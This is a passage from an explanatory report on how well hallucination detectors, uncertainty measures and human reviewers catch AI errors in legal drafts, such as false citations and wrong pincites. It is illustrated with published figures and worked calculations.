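Conversations are harder still, because much of a chatbot's output isn't a factual claim. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 115 chats between legal experts and an Indian consumer-law chatbot. Two earlier detectors often flagged polite offers of help and clarifying questions as hallucinations. The paper's own detector uses a language model to rate how serious each suspected error is, and drops the minor ones. With GPT-4o-mini, it reached 54.3% precision and 94.3%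 recall, for an F1 score (a combined measure of the two) of 68.92%. The recall may be overstated, because the annotators worked from the detector's output and could have missed errors it missed.

### Most flags are false alarms when errors are rare

A quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are false. A court or agency would hope for a much smaller share, and a smaller share would lower a detector's precision. The published figures are enough to estimate the drop.

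The full set has 1,107 false citations and 3,392 correct ones. With 84.4% recall, the GPT-5 agent would flag about 934 of the false ones. Only 40.8% of its flags are real errors, so it would raise about 2,290 flags, of which 1,356 would be false alarms, or 0.40 for every correct citation. By the same calculation, Claude Code would raise about 914 flags, with 695 real errors and 218 false alarms, or about 0.064 false alarms for every correct citation.

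Now suppose the agents check 1,000 citations, of which 20 are false:

- The GPT-5 agent catches about 17 of the 20 and raises 392 false alarms. Only 4% of its flags are real errors.
- Claude Code catches about 13 of the 20 and raises 63 false alarms. About 17% of its flags are real errors.

The table repeats the calculation for different shares of false citations. Its middle row uses the rate Liu and colleagues found in documents written by GPT-5.1.

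| Share of citations that are false | GPT-5 agent: flags that are real errors | Claude Code: flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (the test set) | 41% | 76% |
| 6.57% | 13% | 41% |
| 2% | 4% | 17% |

This is only an illustration, because it assumes that recall and the rate of false alarms stay the same in other documents, and that the 390 test items have the same share of errors as the full set. The agents flagged pieces of text rather than whole citations, so one correct citation could have several false alarms. The 0.40 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 wrongly flagged 40% of the correct citations.

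Verma's results avoid that last problem because he counted whole citations, and they support a similar conclusion. If 2% of the citations in a set of court opinions had the wrong page and there were no other errors, about 15% of Claude Opus 4.6's flags would mark real errors. For GPT-4o, which flagged much more often, about 3% would.

Even at these rates, a detector can save time. A reviewer using Claude Code would check about 76 flagged citations instead of all 1,000. But she would miss the seven of the 20 errors that weren't flagged, and about five in six flags would be false alarms. For half of the flags to mark real errors, Claude Code's false alarm rate would have to fall from about 6.4 to 1.3 per 100 correct citations, without any increase in missed errors.

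### Commercial citation checkers

Lawyers can already get software for this, some of it free. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations*, a column for lawyers choosing a citation checker, describes seven products that do quite different things. CaseRead screens pasted text for fake cases. LawDroid's CiteCheck AI compares citations with public databases such as CourtListener, so it may have the same gaps as the agents that relied on that archive. BriefCatch's RealityCheck combines a database lookup with AI analysis to also look for misquotes and misrepresented holdings. Black gives no accuracy figures for any of them.

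A product sold as a citation checker may not catch content misrepresentation. According to The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings*, the company behind CiteSentinel is still working on a feature to determine whether a case supports the claim. Clearbrief already scores how well the cited source supports each sentence, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). When a judgment is available only on Westlaw, the user has to upload a copy manually.

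Clearbrief's founder, Jackie Schafer, told The Daily Record that her tool can't hallucinate because it follows rules and generates no new text. A tool that generates no text can't invent an explanation like the one Verma saw from GPT-5. Its scores can still be wrong, because a rule can give a high score to a source that covers the same topic as a claim without supporting it.

Filevine, a legal software company, conducted the most detailed test of a commercial product, its own citation checker, using briefs from 68 federal cases in which a judge had already identified suspected AI errors. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports that the checker verified 61.8% of the 2,073 citations, flagged 38.2% for a lawyer to review and marked 8.4% as severe. The checker flagged at least one citation in every brief, and Filevine says it caught the same defects that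 the courts had found.

Some of the examples are impressive. One brief quoted a federal time limit as running from the "first" violation, a word that is not in the statute, and used it to argue that some claims were too late. But the paper is unpublished, and its figures don't include precision, the share of flags that were real problems. All of the roughly 790 flags could be real problems, or only a few dozen. Flags also included citations that the software couldn't access. Every brief was already known to be bad, so the test can't measure how many false alarms the checker would raise on good ones.

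Independent tests of these checkers are hard to find. The best-known outside test of commercial legal AI, by Magesh and colleagues, instead measured how well research tools answered legal questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls that study outdated and says that the products have since improved a great deal. That may well be true, but a court choosing a citation checker can learn little from the old scores or the improvement about how many errors the checker would miss.

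LePhantomCite could fill this gap, and Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies use it to audit products before buying them. An agency would also want to add some of its own past decisions, because a set of federal appeal briefs contains few of the statutes and benefit rules its staff work with. Filevine's collection, for example, doesn't yet include statutes or regulations.

### Errors that no comparison with the source reveals

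All of these detectors ask whether a text matches its sources. A draft ruling can match every source it cites and still be wrong.

One reason is that the law may have changed. A judgment that a higher court has overruled still contains the sentence that the draft quotes. CourtListener doesn't record whether a case is still good law. Lawyers check that with a citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. Even established citators make mistakes. Legal Tech Monitor describes a 2018 study by the law librarian Paul Hellyer, who examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of three citators had labelled the later case's treatment of the earlier one as negative. All three agreed on only 53 pairs. Hellyer put the failure rates at 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite.

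Those rates apply to cases where at least one citator had flagged an issue, so they don't mean that a third of all Shepard's entries are wrong. But they show that adding a citator to a detector wouldn't completely solve the problem. Filevine's new citator instead searches for later rulings with conflicting reasoning, even if they never cite the earlier case. But it works on a passage the user selects, so a lawyer who checks one holding could miss that a higher court reversed the decision on a different point.

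Omitted authority is even harder to detect, because there is no citation for a detector to look up. An agent could search for relevant cases and suggest some, but someone would then have to judge whether any of them controls the appeal, which is a large part of what the referee is there to decide.

The last kind of error is misapplying the law to the facts. Suppose a genuine precedent gives workers good cause to quit when an employer substantially changes their hours. The draft quotes it correctly, cites the right page, and takes every name and date from the record. It also accurately records that the hotel moved Reyes from day shifts to nights, but concludes that this was not a substantial change. Whether it was substantial is a matter of judgment, and no sentence in the precedent or the hearing record would settle it.

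## Can a model's own uncertainty show which cases need a person?

Some detectors don't need a source to compare the text with. They look for signs of uncertainty, either in how much the model's answers vary or in the numbers it computes while answering. If those signs were reliable, an agency could let software decide the appeals where uncertainty is low and send the rest to a referee.

### Asking the same question ten times

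A model with no basis for its answer will often give a different one each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness. The main experiments used ten answers.
2. Software groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "within 11 days" and "no later than the eleventh day" count as one answer.
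3. The software computes the entropy over the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread.

In the simplest version, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose the Nevada agency asks a model which precedent treats a change of shifts as good cause to quit.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten name the same case | 0 |
| Nine name one case, one names another | 0.33 |
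| Four different cases, named 4, 3, 2 and 1 times | 1.28 |
| Ten different cases | 2.30 |

The agency would then pick a cut-off, say 0.5, and send anything above it to a person.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 for telling right answers from wrong ones. Entropy over the exact wording, which treats a rephrased answer as a new one, had an AUC of 0.69. The questions covered trivia, biology and arithmetic, not law, and the models, such as Llama 2, are now old.

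The grouping can also go wrong. In one example, the software put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and flagged a correct answer. A draft ruling is harder to check because it makes many claims. Farquhar and colleagues split long texts into claims, had a model write questions about each claim, and sampled new answers to every question. That takes a lot of computing, although *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a way to get the same performance with 41% fewer sampled answers on average.

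Semantic entropy would be more useful for checking what a real case held, or how a rule applies to the facts, than for finding invented cases. It should detect invented cases easily, since a model that makes up a case name will probably make up a different one next time, but a database lookup catches them with less computation.

### Reading the model's activations

Internal-state methods need only one answer. As a language model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. Given enough answers already marked right or wrong, a small classifier can learn which activation patterns tend to accompany the wrong ones.

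Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*, tried this on two legal tasks with three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) found a violation. The other, which they call bail decision prediction, used Indian Supreme Court cases from the ILDC dataset. The models read each case and answered in one word, such as "Accept" or "Reject".

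The researchers ran each model on 5,082 Indian and 7,100 European training cases and recorded the activations at the first token of its answer. They marked an answer right if it matched the court's decision. They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 256 units, to predict from the activations whether an answer was right. They used 60% of the examples for training and the rest for tuning and testing. They built several versions using activations from different parts of the model, and most had an AUC above 0.85 on the held-out examples.

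The final test used 1,517 other Indian cases and 2,998 other European ones. When the detector marked an answer as wrong, the system either abstained or reversed it. The table gives the highest accuracy among four detectors for each model.

| Model and cases | Alone | Reversing suspect answers | Abstaining: accuracy on cases decided | Abstaining: share decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Indian | 54.84% | 74.85% | 84.52% | 43.44% |
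| Mistral, Indian | 58.78% | 73.15% | 79.15% | 54.38% |
| Qwen, Indian | 59.20% | 75.74% | 74.17% | 72.38% |
| Llama, European | 55.17% | 75.14% | 79.39% | 45.83% |
| Mistral, European | 61.27% | 73.07% | 82.15% | 52.85% |
| Qwen, European | 54.14% | 73.05% | 75.33% | 60.87% |

The 84.52% accuracy covers only the 659 cases that the system decided, and it got about 102 of those wrong. It abstained on the other 858 of the 1,517 cases (56.56%), including roughly 280 that Llama alone would have got right. A court using this system would still need a person for more than half its cases, and the system would decide about 15% of the rest wrongly, with no person checking them.

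The models' accuracy on their own was also very low. In the European test set, 1,974 of the 2,998 cases were violations, so a program that always answered "violation" would score 65.8%, better than any of the three models alone. A smaller problem is that two detectors built from different parts of Llama have identical figures on all five measures in the European results, which looks like a copying error.

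### What the Indian dataset records

ILDC is a dataset of Supreme Court of India cases of all kinds, not a bail dataset. Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *ILDC for CJPE*, using cases decided between 1947 and April 2020. Each label records whether the court accepted or rejected the appeal. Some of the cases may concern bail, but nobody selected them for that. Even in their prompt to the models, Santra and colleagues asked about an "appeal" and never mentioned bail.

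The task also differs from deciding a case. Malik and colleagues deleted only the closing part of each published judgment, which states the decision, so the model can still read much of the court's reasoning. In their experiments, models that could read only part of a document did best with the last 512 tokens, where judges usually explain the result. To avoid this, *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) gives models the facts, statutes and precedents instead. A Nevada referee's file contains no partly written judgment unless the AI has drafted one.

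Five legal experts read 56 of these documents and guessed the outcome correctly 94% of the time on average, without skipping any. The sample is small, but the system's 84.52% on the cases it selected is well below the experts' average.

### Reversing an answer makes the detector the judge

When there are only two possible answers, marking one as wrong is the same as choosing the other. If Llama answers "Reject" and the detector marks that as wrong, the system outputs "Accept". The detector therefore determines the outcome of every case, even when it keeps Llama's answer. It learned to do this from the outcomes of about 3,000 past appeals, so the combined system is in effect an outcome predictor that uses Llama to turn the text into numbers.

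Llama scored 74.85% at predicting outcomes, slightly below an earlier model. In 2021, Malik and colleagues' best classifier, trained on the same set of cases, reached about 76% on the same test cases.

This also explains why abstaining gave lower accuracy than reversing for Qwen on the Indian cases. If a detector gives an answer a 90% chance of being wrong, it gives the opposite answer a 90% chance of being right, so its uncertainty about the case is low. The cases that most need a person are those where the probability is close to 50%, and a system that abstains whenever the detector labels an answer wrong doesn't pick those out.

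Reversing would work even worse on a written ruling, because changing the last line of a draft from "denied" to "granted" would leave in place several pages of reasons for denying the claim.

A more basic problem is that "correct" here means only that the answer matched what a court once did. The court may have been wrong, or the law may have changed. In the Los Angeles audit, the court had granted default judgment in all 188 cases, so a program that always answered "grant" would have scored 100%, even though 4% of those judgments had a major defect. A ruling can also reach the right outcome while citing an invented case. Santra and colleagues' results are based on one-word answers, which cite nothing, so they are evidence about predicting outcomes, not about catching false citations.

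### Deciding fewer cases to make fewer errors

Abstention is always a trade-off, which researchers study under the name selective prediction. Two numbers describe it:

Coverage = cases the system decides / all cases

Selective risk = wrong decisions / cases the system decides

Requiring more confidence lowers coverage. It also lowers the risk, provided that the confidence score really does separate right answers from wrong ones.

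An agency that uses a particular confidence level as its cut-off also needs the score to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If only 75 out of 100 such answers are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages these gaps across confidence levels.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) measured this on 200 ECtHR cases. The average gap was about 16 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20 for GPT-5.5. Combining the models' scores for individual paragraphs with standard probability formulas widened the gap to about 46 points for both models. The formulas assumed that 90% of cases were violations, as in the training data, but only half of the 200 cases were.

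Good calibration isn't enough either. In a set where 90% of cases are violations, a program that answers "violation, 90% sure" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help choose which cases to refer for human review.

Saka, who works at the legal AI company JudicialMind, then built a system to decide the easy cases and refer the rest. On 1,000 ECtHR cases, it decided only 14% and was right in 96.8% of those. But 89.8% of the full set were violations, so always answering "violation" would have been right almost 90% of the time with no referrals. The result also seems to involve no language model, since Opus and GPT-5.5 scored only the 200 cases and the 1,000-case tests used a simpler program based on word frequencies. The result is decent evidence that careful thresholds can work on legal cases, but not that a language model's own uncertainty shows when it is wrong.

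### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the cut-off with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the agency has 99 past appeals with outcomes it trusts, and wants 90% coverage, meaning that the method's set of possible outcomes includes the right one 90% of the time.

1. For each past appeal, the software takes the probability that the model gave to the true outcome and subtracts it from 1. A high score means the model did badly.
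2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. Say this is 0.7.
3. For a new appeal, it keeps every outcome with a score of 0.7 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.3.

If the model gives "deny" 85% and "grant" 15%, only "deny" remains, and the software can decide the appeal. If the split is 60–40, both remain and the appeal goes to a referee. Over many appeals, the remaining outcomes will include the right one at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is.

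Even with a 90% guarantee, more than 10% of the software's decisions can be wrong. A set containing both outcomes can't be wrong, so all the errors fall in the appeals that the software decides. If it decides half of all appeals, up to 20% of those decisions could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. With a 90% target, Saka's untuned version decided 52% of the cases and got 14.6% of those wrong.

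Other methods directly limit the error rate among the decided cases, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) does for question answering. This is closer to what an agency needs, but no such method makes the model itself more accurate. *BARS* (2026) cites a proof that when the model's basic error rate is too high, any method of this kind has to abstain on a fixed share of cases.

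Rare outcomes are also difficult because there are few past examples to calibrate on. Even if a system makes no errors in 25 cases, its true error rate could still be 11%. Saka's system was tuned to keep errors below 5% for each outcome separately, but for the rare outcome, "no violation", it exceeded that limit in 46% of trials. If an agency rightly refuses most appeals, the people who should win would be the least protected from errors.

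All of these guarantees depend on exchangeability. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes this as the only assumption that conformal risk control makes about the data. It means, roughly, that the past cases and the new one are like random draws from the same pool, so swapping them would make no detectable difference.

A change in the law breaks this assumption. Suppose Nevada passes a law that any move to night shifts is good cause to quit. The past appeals were decided under the old rule, and the model may stay as confident as before. The software would then get many of the night-shift appeals wrong without referring more appeals than usual.

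A change in caseload can do the same. Suppose the model gets 40% of shift-change appeals wrong, but these make up only 1% of past cases, so they add just 0.4 percentage points to its overall error rate. If a hotel chain then moves hundreds of workers to nights and these appeals grow to 30% of the caseload, they add 12 points. The agency can recalibrate, but only after people have decided enough of the new appeals.

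Santra and colleagues' results may contain a mild example. The court had accepted 38% of the appeals in the Indian training set but 50% of those in the test set. Llama's best detector had an AUC of 0.95 on held-out training cases. On the test cases, it had to withhold 34% of the right answers to catch 85% of the wrong ones, which is worse than expected from that AUC. Malik and colleagues divided the cases at random rather than by date, so neither study tests how a system trained on old law performs on new law.

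### Setting the referral threshold

How sure the software should be depends on what mistakes cost. Let p be the chance that its answer is wrong, C the cost of a wrong decision and R the cost of a review. Issuing the decision without review costs p × C on average, so the agency should refer the case when

p > R / C

Saka derives the same rule, and *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) traces the general idea to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957.

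Suppose a review costs $30. If wrongly refusing benefits costs $1,500, including the harm to the claimant, the agency should refer any refusal with more than a 2% chance of being wrong to a person. If wrongly granting them costs $600, the limit for a grant is 5%, so a refusal needs higher confidence than a grant to skip review.

The rule assumes that reviewers fix every error. If they miss a share m of the errors, the limit becomes R / ((1 − m) × C). With a 40% miss rate, the limit for refusals rises from 2% to 3.3%. The rule therefore allows more unreviewed decisions when reviewers are worse, which is a bad incentive for an agency that could improve its reviews instead.

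Estimates of how much worse an error is than an unnecessary review are mostly guesswork. *Commit or Abstain?* found no empirical estimate for wrong citations in legal research, so it tried ratios of 1, 5 and 10. The agency pays for the review while the claimant bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal, so an agency that considers only its own costs will refer too few cases.

I think p is the harder problem, because a 2% limit is meaningless if the model's stated confidence is off by 16 points, as it was on average for Opus 4.8.

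### When the model is wrong every time

The main objection to relying on a model's uncertainty is that a model can be wrong without being unsure. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how serious the problem is on trivia and science questions. It called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Semantic entropy detected these errors about as well as guessing or worse, with an AUC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. This failure is almost true by definition, since answers that all mean the same thing have zero semantic entropy. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller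 ones, but about as many self-consistent errors.

Classifiers that use the model's activations did better on self-consistent errors, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.86 when the researchers trained and tested them on the same kind of question. The AUC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when the researchers trained the classifiers on one set of questions and tested them on the other. An agency would also need access to the model's activations, which companies selling closed models often don't provide.

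The legal evidence is similar. In Saka's 200 cases, a conformal check on Opus 4.8's own probabilities sent 68.5% of the model's errors to a person. The other 31.5% looked certain enough to decide automatically.

*Commit or Abstain?* tested a situation closer to legal research. Models read a passage from a judgment and had to choose which of five holdings the cited case stood for, or "none of these". The right holding was missing in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, and six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those. These were mostly small, cheap models on their lowest reasoning settings, so the strongest models may do better.

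The test also included "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding on 30% of the questions with no right answer. But it also abstained on 26% of the questions that did have one, compared with under 8% for every generative model, so sending its abstentions to a person would mean a lot of extra reviews.

RAG could make consistent errors more common. If the search program fetches the same overruled judgment every time, all ten answers may repeat its outdated rule, and the semantic entropy would then be zero.

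A second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues raised their AUC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 by adding a second model's activations. *Commit or Abstain?* accepted the best generative model's answer only when a decision model agreed, and sent disagreements to a person. This halved the generative model's wrong citations.

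Two models can still make the same mistake, though. In one question from that test, the correct holding was not among the choices, and all six generative models, from five companies, picked the same wrong one. Three of the four decision models correctly answered "none of these".

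## Do a reviewer and a detector together do better than either alone?

Pairing a model with a person, like pairing two models, helps only if the two make different mistakes. In the best legal test of such a pair, the researchers who audited default judgments in Los Angeles built an AI tool for reviewing those cases, then measured how well law students did with and without it, and how well the tool did alone.

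### Law students with the Default Assistant

The tool, which Worledge and colleagues call the Default Assistant, works through the legal requirements one by one. It fetches the pages of the case file that best match a requirement, and a language model (GPT-4.1) copies the relevant quotes and tables. Ordinary software then looks for each of these in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model uses the remaining passages to recommend marking the requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and writes an explanation that links to them in the file.

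The researchers randomly assigned the 66 law students to work with or without the tool, and each group produced 204 case reviews. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time. They saved about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half over all seven.

| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with tool |
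|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the debt was too old | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Whether the request matched the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
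| Average | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The students gained far more from the tool than they added to it. Students with the tool beat the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, and Worledge and colleagues did not show that this difference was more than chance. The tool alone did better on the remaining requirement.

Most of the gain came from fewer wrongful rejections. Students with the tool made about 70, compared with about 128 for those without it. On the five requirements for which the cases contained defects, students with the tool caught 75 of 89 defects and those without it caught 67, so the miss rate was 16% with the tool and 25% without. Six of the eight extra catches were on whether the request matched the complaint. On addresses, students with the tool caught one defect fewer.

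Court staff in Los Angeles reject almost nothing, whereas the unaided students rejected too much. Worledge and colleagues therefore suggest that the tool might do more to help reviewers catch errors in the real court than it did in the experiment, which is plausible but untested.

Some students relied on the tool too much. In a few cases across the requirements, the tool was wrong and a student using it agreed, while an unaided student got the answer right. More often, the tool was right and kept a student from making a mistake. The session lasted only four hours, though, and people may check less after months with a tool that is right 93% of the time. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

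The Default Assistant checks debt buyers' paperwork against a list of legal requirements rather than detecting AI hallucinations. It always has the complete file, whereas a hallucination detector checking a draft ruling may not have the judgment that the draft cites. If the cited case is invented, there is no passage to show.

The tool's help with finding facts is the benefit most likely to carry over. It cut errors by 47% to 62% on payment dates, addresses and balances, where the reviewer must search many pages for a fact that is easy to confirm once found. A detector that puts the cited page next to the draft's claim would give a referee similar help with quotations and pincites. Deciding whether a holding supports a claim takes more reasoning and is more like tracing the chain of ownership, where the improvements in accuracy and speed were too small to rule out chance.

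### Checking a summary of testimony

Another legal tool does check AI-written text. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, describe a prototype for lawyers who use AI to summarise depositions, which are transcripts of testimony given under oath before trial. They did not test it on users, so there is no evidence yet that it helps them.

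The prototype has a language model list the facts in the transcript, with the page and line for each. A model then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary, and checks whether the summary's citations support its claims. In one example, a summary gave the value of a life insurance policy as $10 million. The cited testimony mentioned the amount but not life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as insufficient. The user sees the transcript, the summary and the suspected problems side by side, and makes all the edits.

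The list of missing facts is the most interesting feature because citation checkers don't provide one. If a summary of the hotel worker's hearing left out her text message about her shifts, the list might reveal the omission. But if the model also left the message off the list, the summary would look complete. The list could also be very long, because the transcripts in the prototype average about 3,760 lines and any good summary leaves most of that out.

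### What warnings do to readers

Most experiments on warnings about AI text come from outside law. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the research and found that general warnings about hallucinations had the weakest and most mixed effects. These warnings are probably popular because an agency can add them to every draft at almost no cost. More specific cues about where AI tends to fail look promising, but the evidence is limited.

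*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) reports one of the more encouraging results. It compared tailored warnings on RAG answers with standard warnings and no warnings. People who saw tailored warnings were the most accurate, with 89% correct when the answers contained low-level hallucinations and 81% when they contained high-level ones.

A correct warning can also fail to help the person who reads it. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a language model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, but its fact checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while human-written fact checks did.

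How much of its work the software shows also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of them correctly, and individual participants 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's repeated answers agreed least, people did better, judging 71.3% correctly compared with the AI's 60.5%.

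The researchers then gave new groups different amounts of help with these hard sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages raised people's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people did worse than those with no help, and the overall gain disappeared.

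Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier legal experiment with a similar result. Highlighting passages in legal complaints let law students finish 30% faster with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A detector for draft rulings should probably show the referee the cited page before, or instead of, its own verdict.

The best combination in the DeepMind experiment used the AI's verdict on sentences where it was confident and a majority vote of people who were shown evidence on the rest. It reached 91.3%, better than the AI or people alone. This is the clearest case here of people improving on a machine, but the 3.6-point gain is probably a little too high because the researchers picked the confidence cut-off using the same sentences and many participants had already practised the task. In a later round with practised participants, the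 combination reached 90.3% when people had no assistance. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An experienced referee might therefore gain less from a detector than a new referee would.

More accurate flags may not solve this. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave 42 professional translators machine translations with suspected errors highlighted. Human and automatic highlights differed only modestly in how well they worked, and their effectiveness depended heavily on the subject, the language and the translator's speed.

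### When does adding a detector help?

Three miss rates determine whether a reviewer should use a detector:

- h is the share of errors that the reviewer misses without the detector.
- d is the share that the detector misses.
- k is the share of the detector's misses that the reviewer also misses when using it.

If the reviewer follows up every flag correctly, an error gets through only when the detector and the reviewer both miss it. The pair's miss rate is therefore d × k, and the pair does better than the reviewer alone only if

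d × k < h

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) takes a similar approach to computer-aided X-ray reading, treating the reader and the software as one system that can fail.

Suppose h is 40% and k is 80%. Both numbers are assumptions, but k should be higher than h because errors that software misses are often hard for people to see too. The table applies these values to the detectors that Liu and colleagues tested.

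| Type of error and detector | Detector alone misses | Reviewer alone misses | Pair misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases, most models | Up to 20% | 40% | Up to 16% |
| Wrong pincites, GPT-5 agent | 47.2% | 40% | 37.8% |
| Wrong pincites, Claude Code | 96.4% | 40% | 77.1% |

The detector alone is better than the reviewer at finding non-existent cases. All but one of the models missed fewer than 20% of them, and the GPT-5 agent missed none in the test. Someone still has to check the flags, because some will be for real cases that the database lacks.

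For wrong pincites, adding the GPT-5 agent barely helps the reviewer. The agent alone would do worse than the two together, missing 47.2% of the errors.

The Claude Code result, in which adding a detector nearly doubles the number of missed errors, is possible only if the detector changes how the reviewer reads. A reviewer who reads as carefully as before will catch everything she would have caught alone, and correct flags can only add to that. Her d × k therefore cannot exceed h, so with Claude Code her k could be at most about 41%. A k of 80% would mean that she had stopped looking carefully for errors the detector had not flagged.

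With the GPT-5 agent, k could be 80% without any carelessness, simply because the agent and the reviewer find the same pincites hard to check. If their misses were unrelated, k would be 40% and the pair would miss only 19%. A detector that was just as accurate but caught different errors from the reviewer could therefore halve the pair's misses.

People don't seem to account for this overlap. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the paper's researchers suggested training AI to focus on information people aren't already looking at. For draft rulings, that might mean using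 a detector that focuses on pincites and omissions, even if its overall score is lower.

### Clean reports and false alarms

The best measurement of false reassurance comes from video game testing. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for visual defects with or without an AI's opinion. Of the defects the AI missed, people who saw its opinion found 24.6%, compared with 34.8% for people working alone. The AI's opinion therefore raised k in the formula, the share of these defects that people also missed, from about 65% to 75%.

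A similar increase in k, from 80% to 90%, would make the GPT-5 agent harmful for pincites, because the pair would then miss 42.5% of the errors, more than the reviewer alone. People in the game study who also received detailed information about defects did not have this problem and found 35.7%. Telling a referee which errors the detector often misses might therefore keep her from trusting a clean report too much, though nobody seems to have tested this on legal text.

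Skilled reviewers may be especially vulnerable to a detector's misses. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) describes studies of spell-checking and mammography in which the more able users overlooked more of the cases the software missed than they did when working without it. Less able users were harmed less. One explanation is that a skilled reader who hesitates over a difficult case takes the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, while a less skilled reader would not have noticed anything.

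False alarms cause a different problem, because the reviewer may stop following up flags correctly. If she wrongly dismisses a share f of the correct flags, the pair's miss rate becomes

d × k + (1 − d) × f

With the GPT-5 agent and pincites, the pair loses its small advantage once f is above about 4%. That level would be easy to reach, because when 2% of citations are false, a referee who dismissed all the agent's flags without looking would be right about 96% of the time.

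False alarms can also raise k. Gadala and colleagues cite a mammography study in which more false prompts made readers miss more possible cancers in areas without prompts. A simpler reason to expect this in legal work is that a referee who spends part of her half hour on false alarms has less time for the rest of the draft.

An agency could make the detector flag less often, but this raises d, and there may be no single best setting. In Gadala and colleagues' own experiment, 47 people corrected text with a simulated spell-checker that sometimes missed errors or flagged correct words. A more sensitive setting reduced mistakes by 30% for the better spellers on easier passages, but which setting worked better depended on both the person and the text. People also weren't significantly more likely to prefer the setting that worked better for them, so an agency can't rely on its referees' preferences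 to choose one.

### Four ways to divide the work

An agency also has to decide whether a person or the detector checks the draft first, and how much the person reads. The table compares four arrangements for pincites, using the GPT-5 agent's 47.2% miss rate. It assumes that k is 80% if the referee reads the draft before seeing the flags and 90% if she sees the flags first. It also assumes that every flag is followed up correctly and that the random sample is checked without error.

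| Arrangement | What a person reads | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Detector first | Every draft, with the flags already on it | 42.5% |
| Reviewer first | Every draft, then the flags | 37.8% |
| Flagged cases only | Only what the detector flags | 47.2% |
| Flagged cases plus a random 5% of the rest | What the detector flags, and the sample | 44.8% |

**Detector first** is the fastest way to review every draft, because the flags tell the referee where to start. Its weakness is that a clean report can influence her whole reading. But people don't always defer to a machine that goes first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared mammogram readings in which either AI or a person gave the first opinion. Final accuracy was lower with AI first (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI had more false alarms at the chosen threshold. Yet the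 second reader's odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI.

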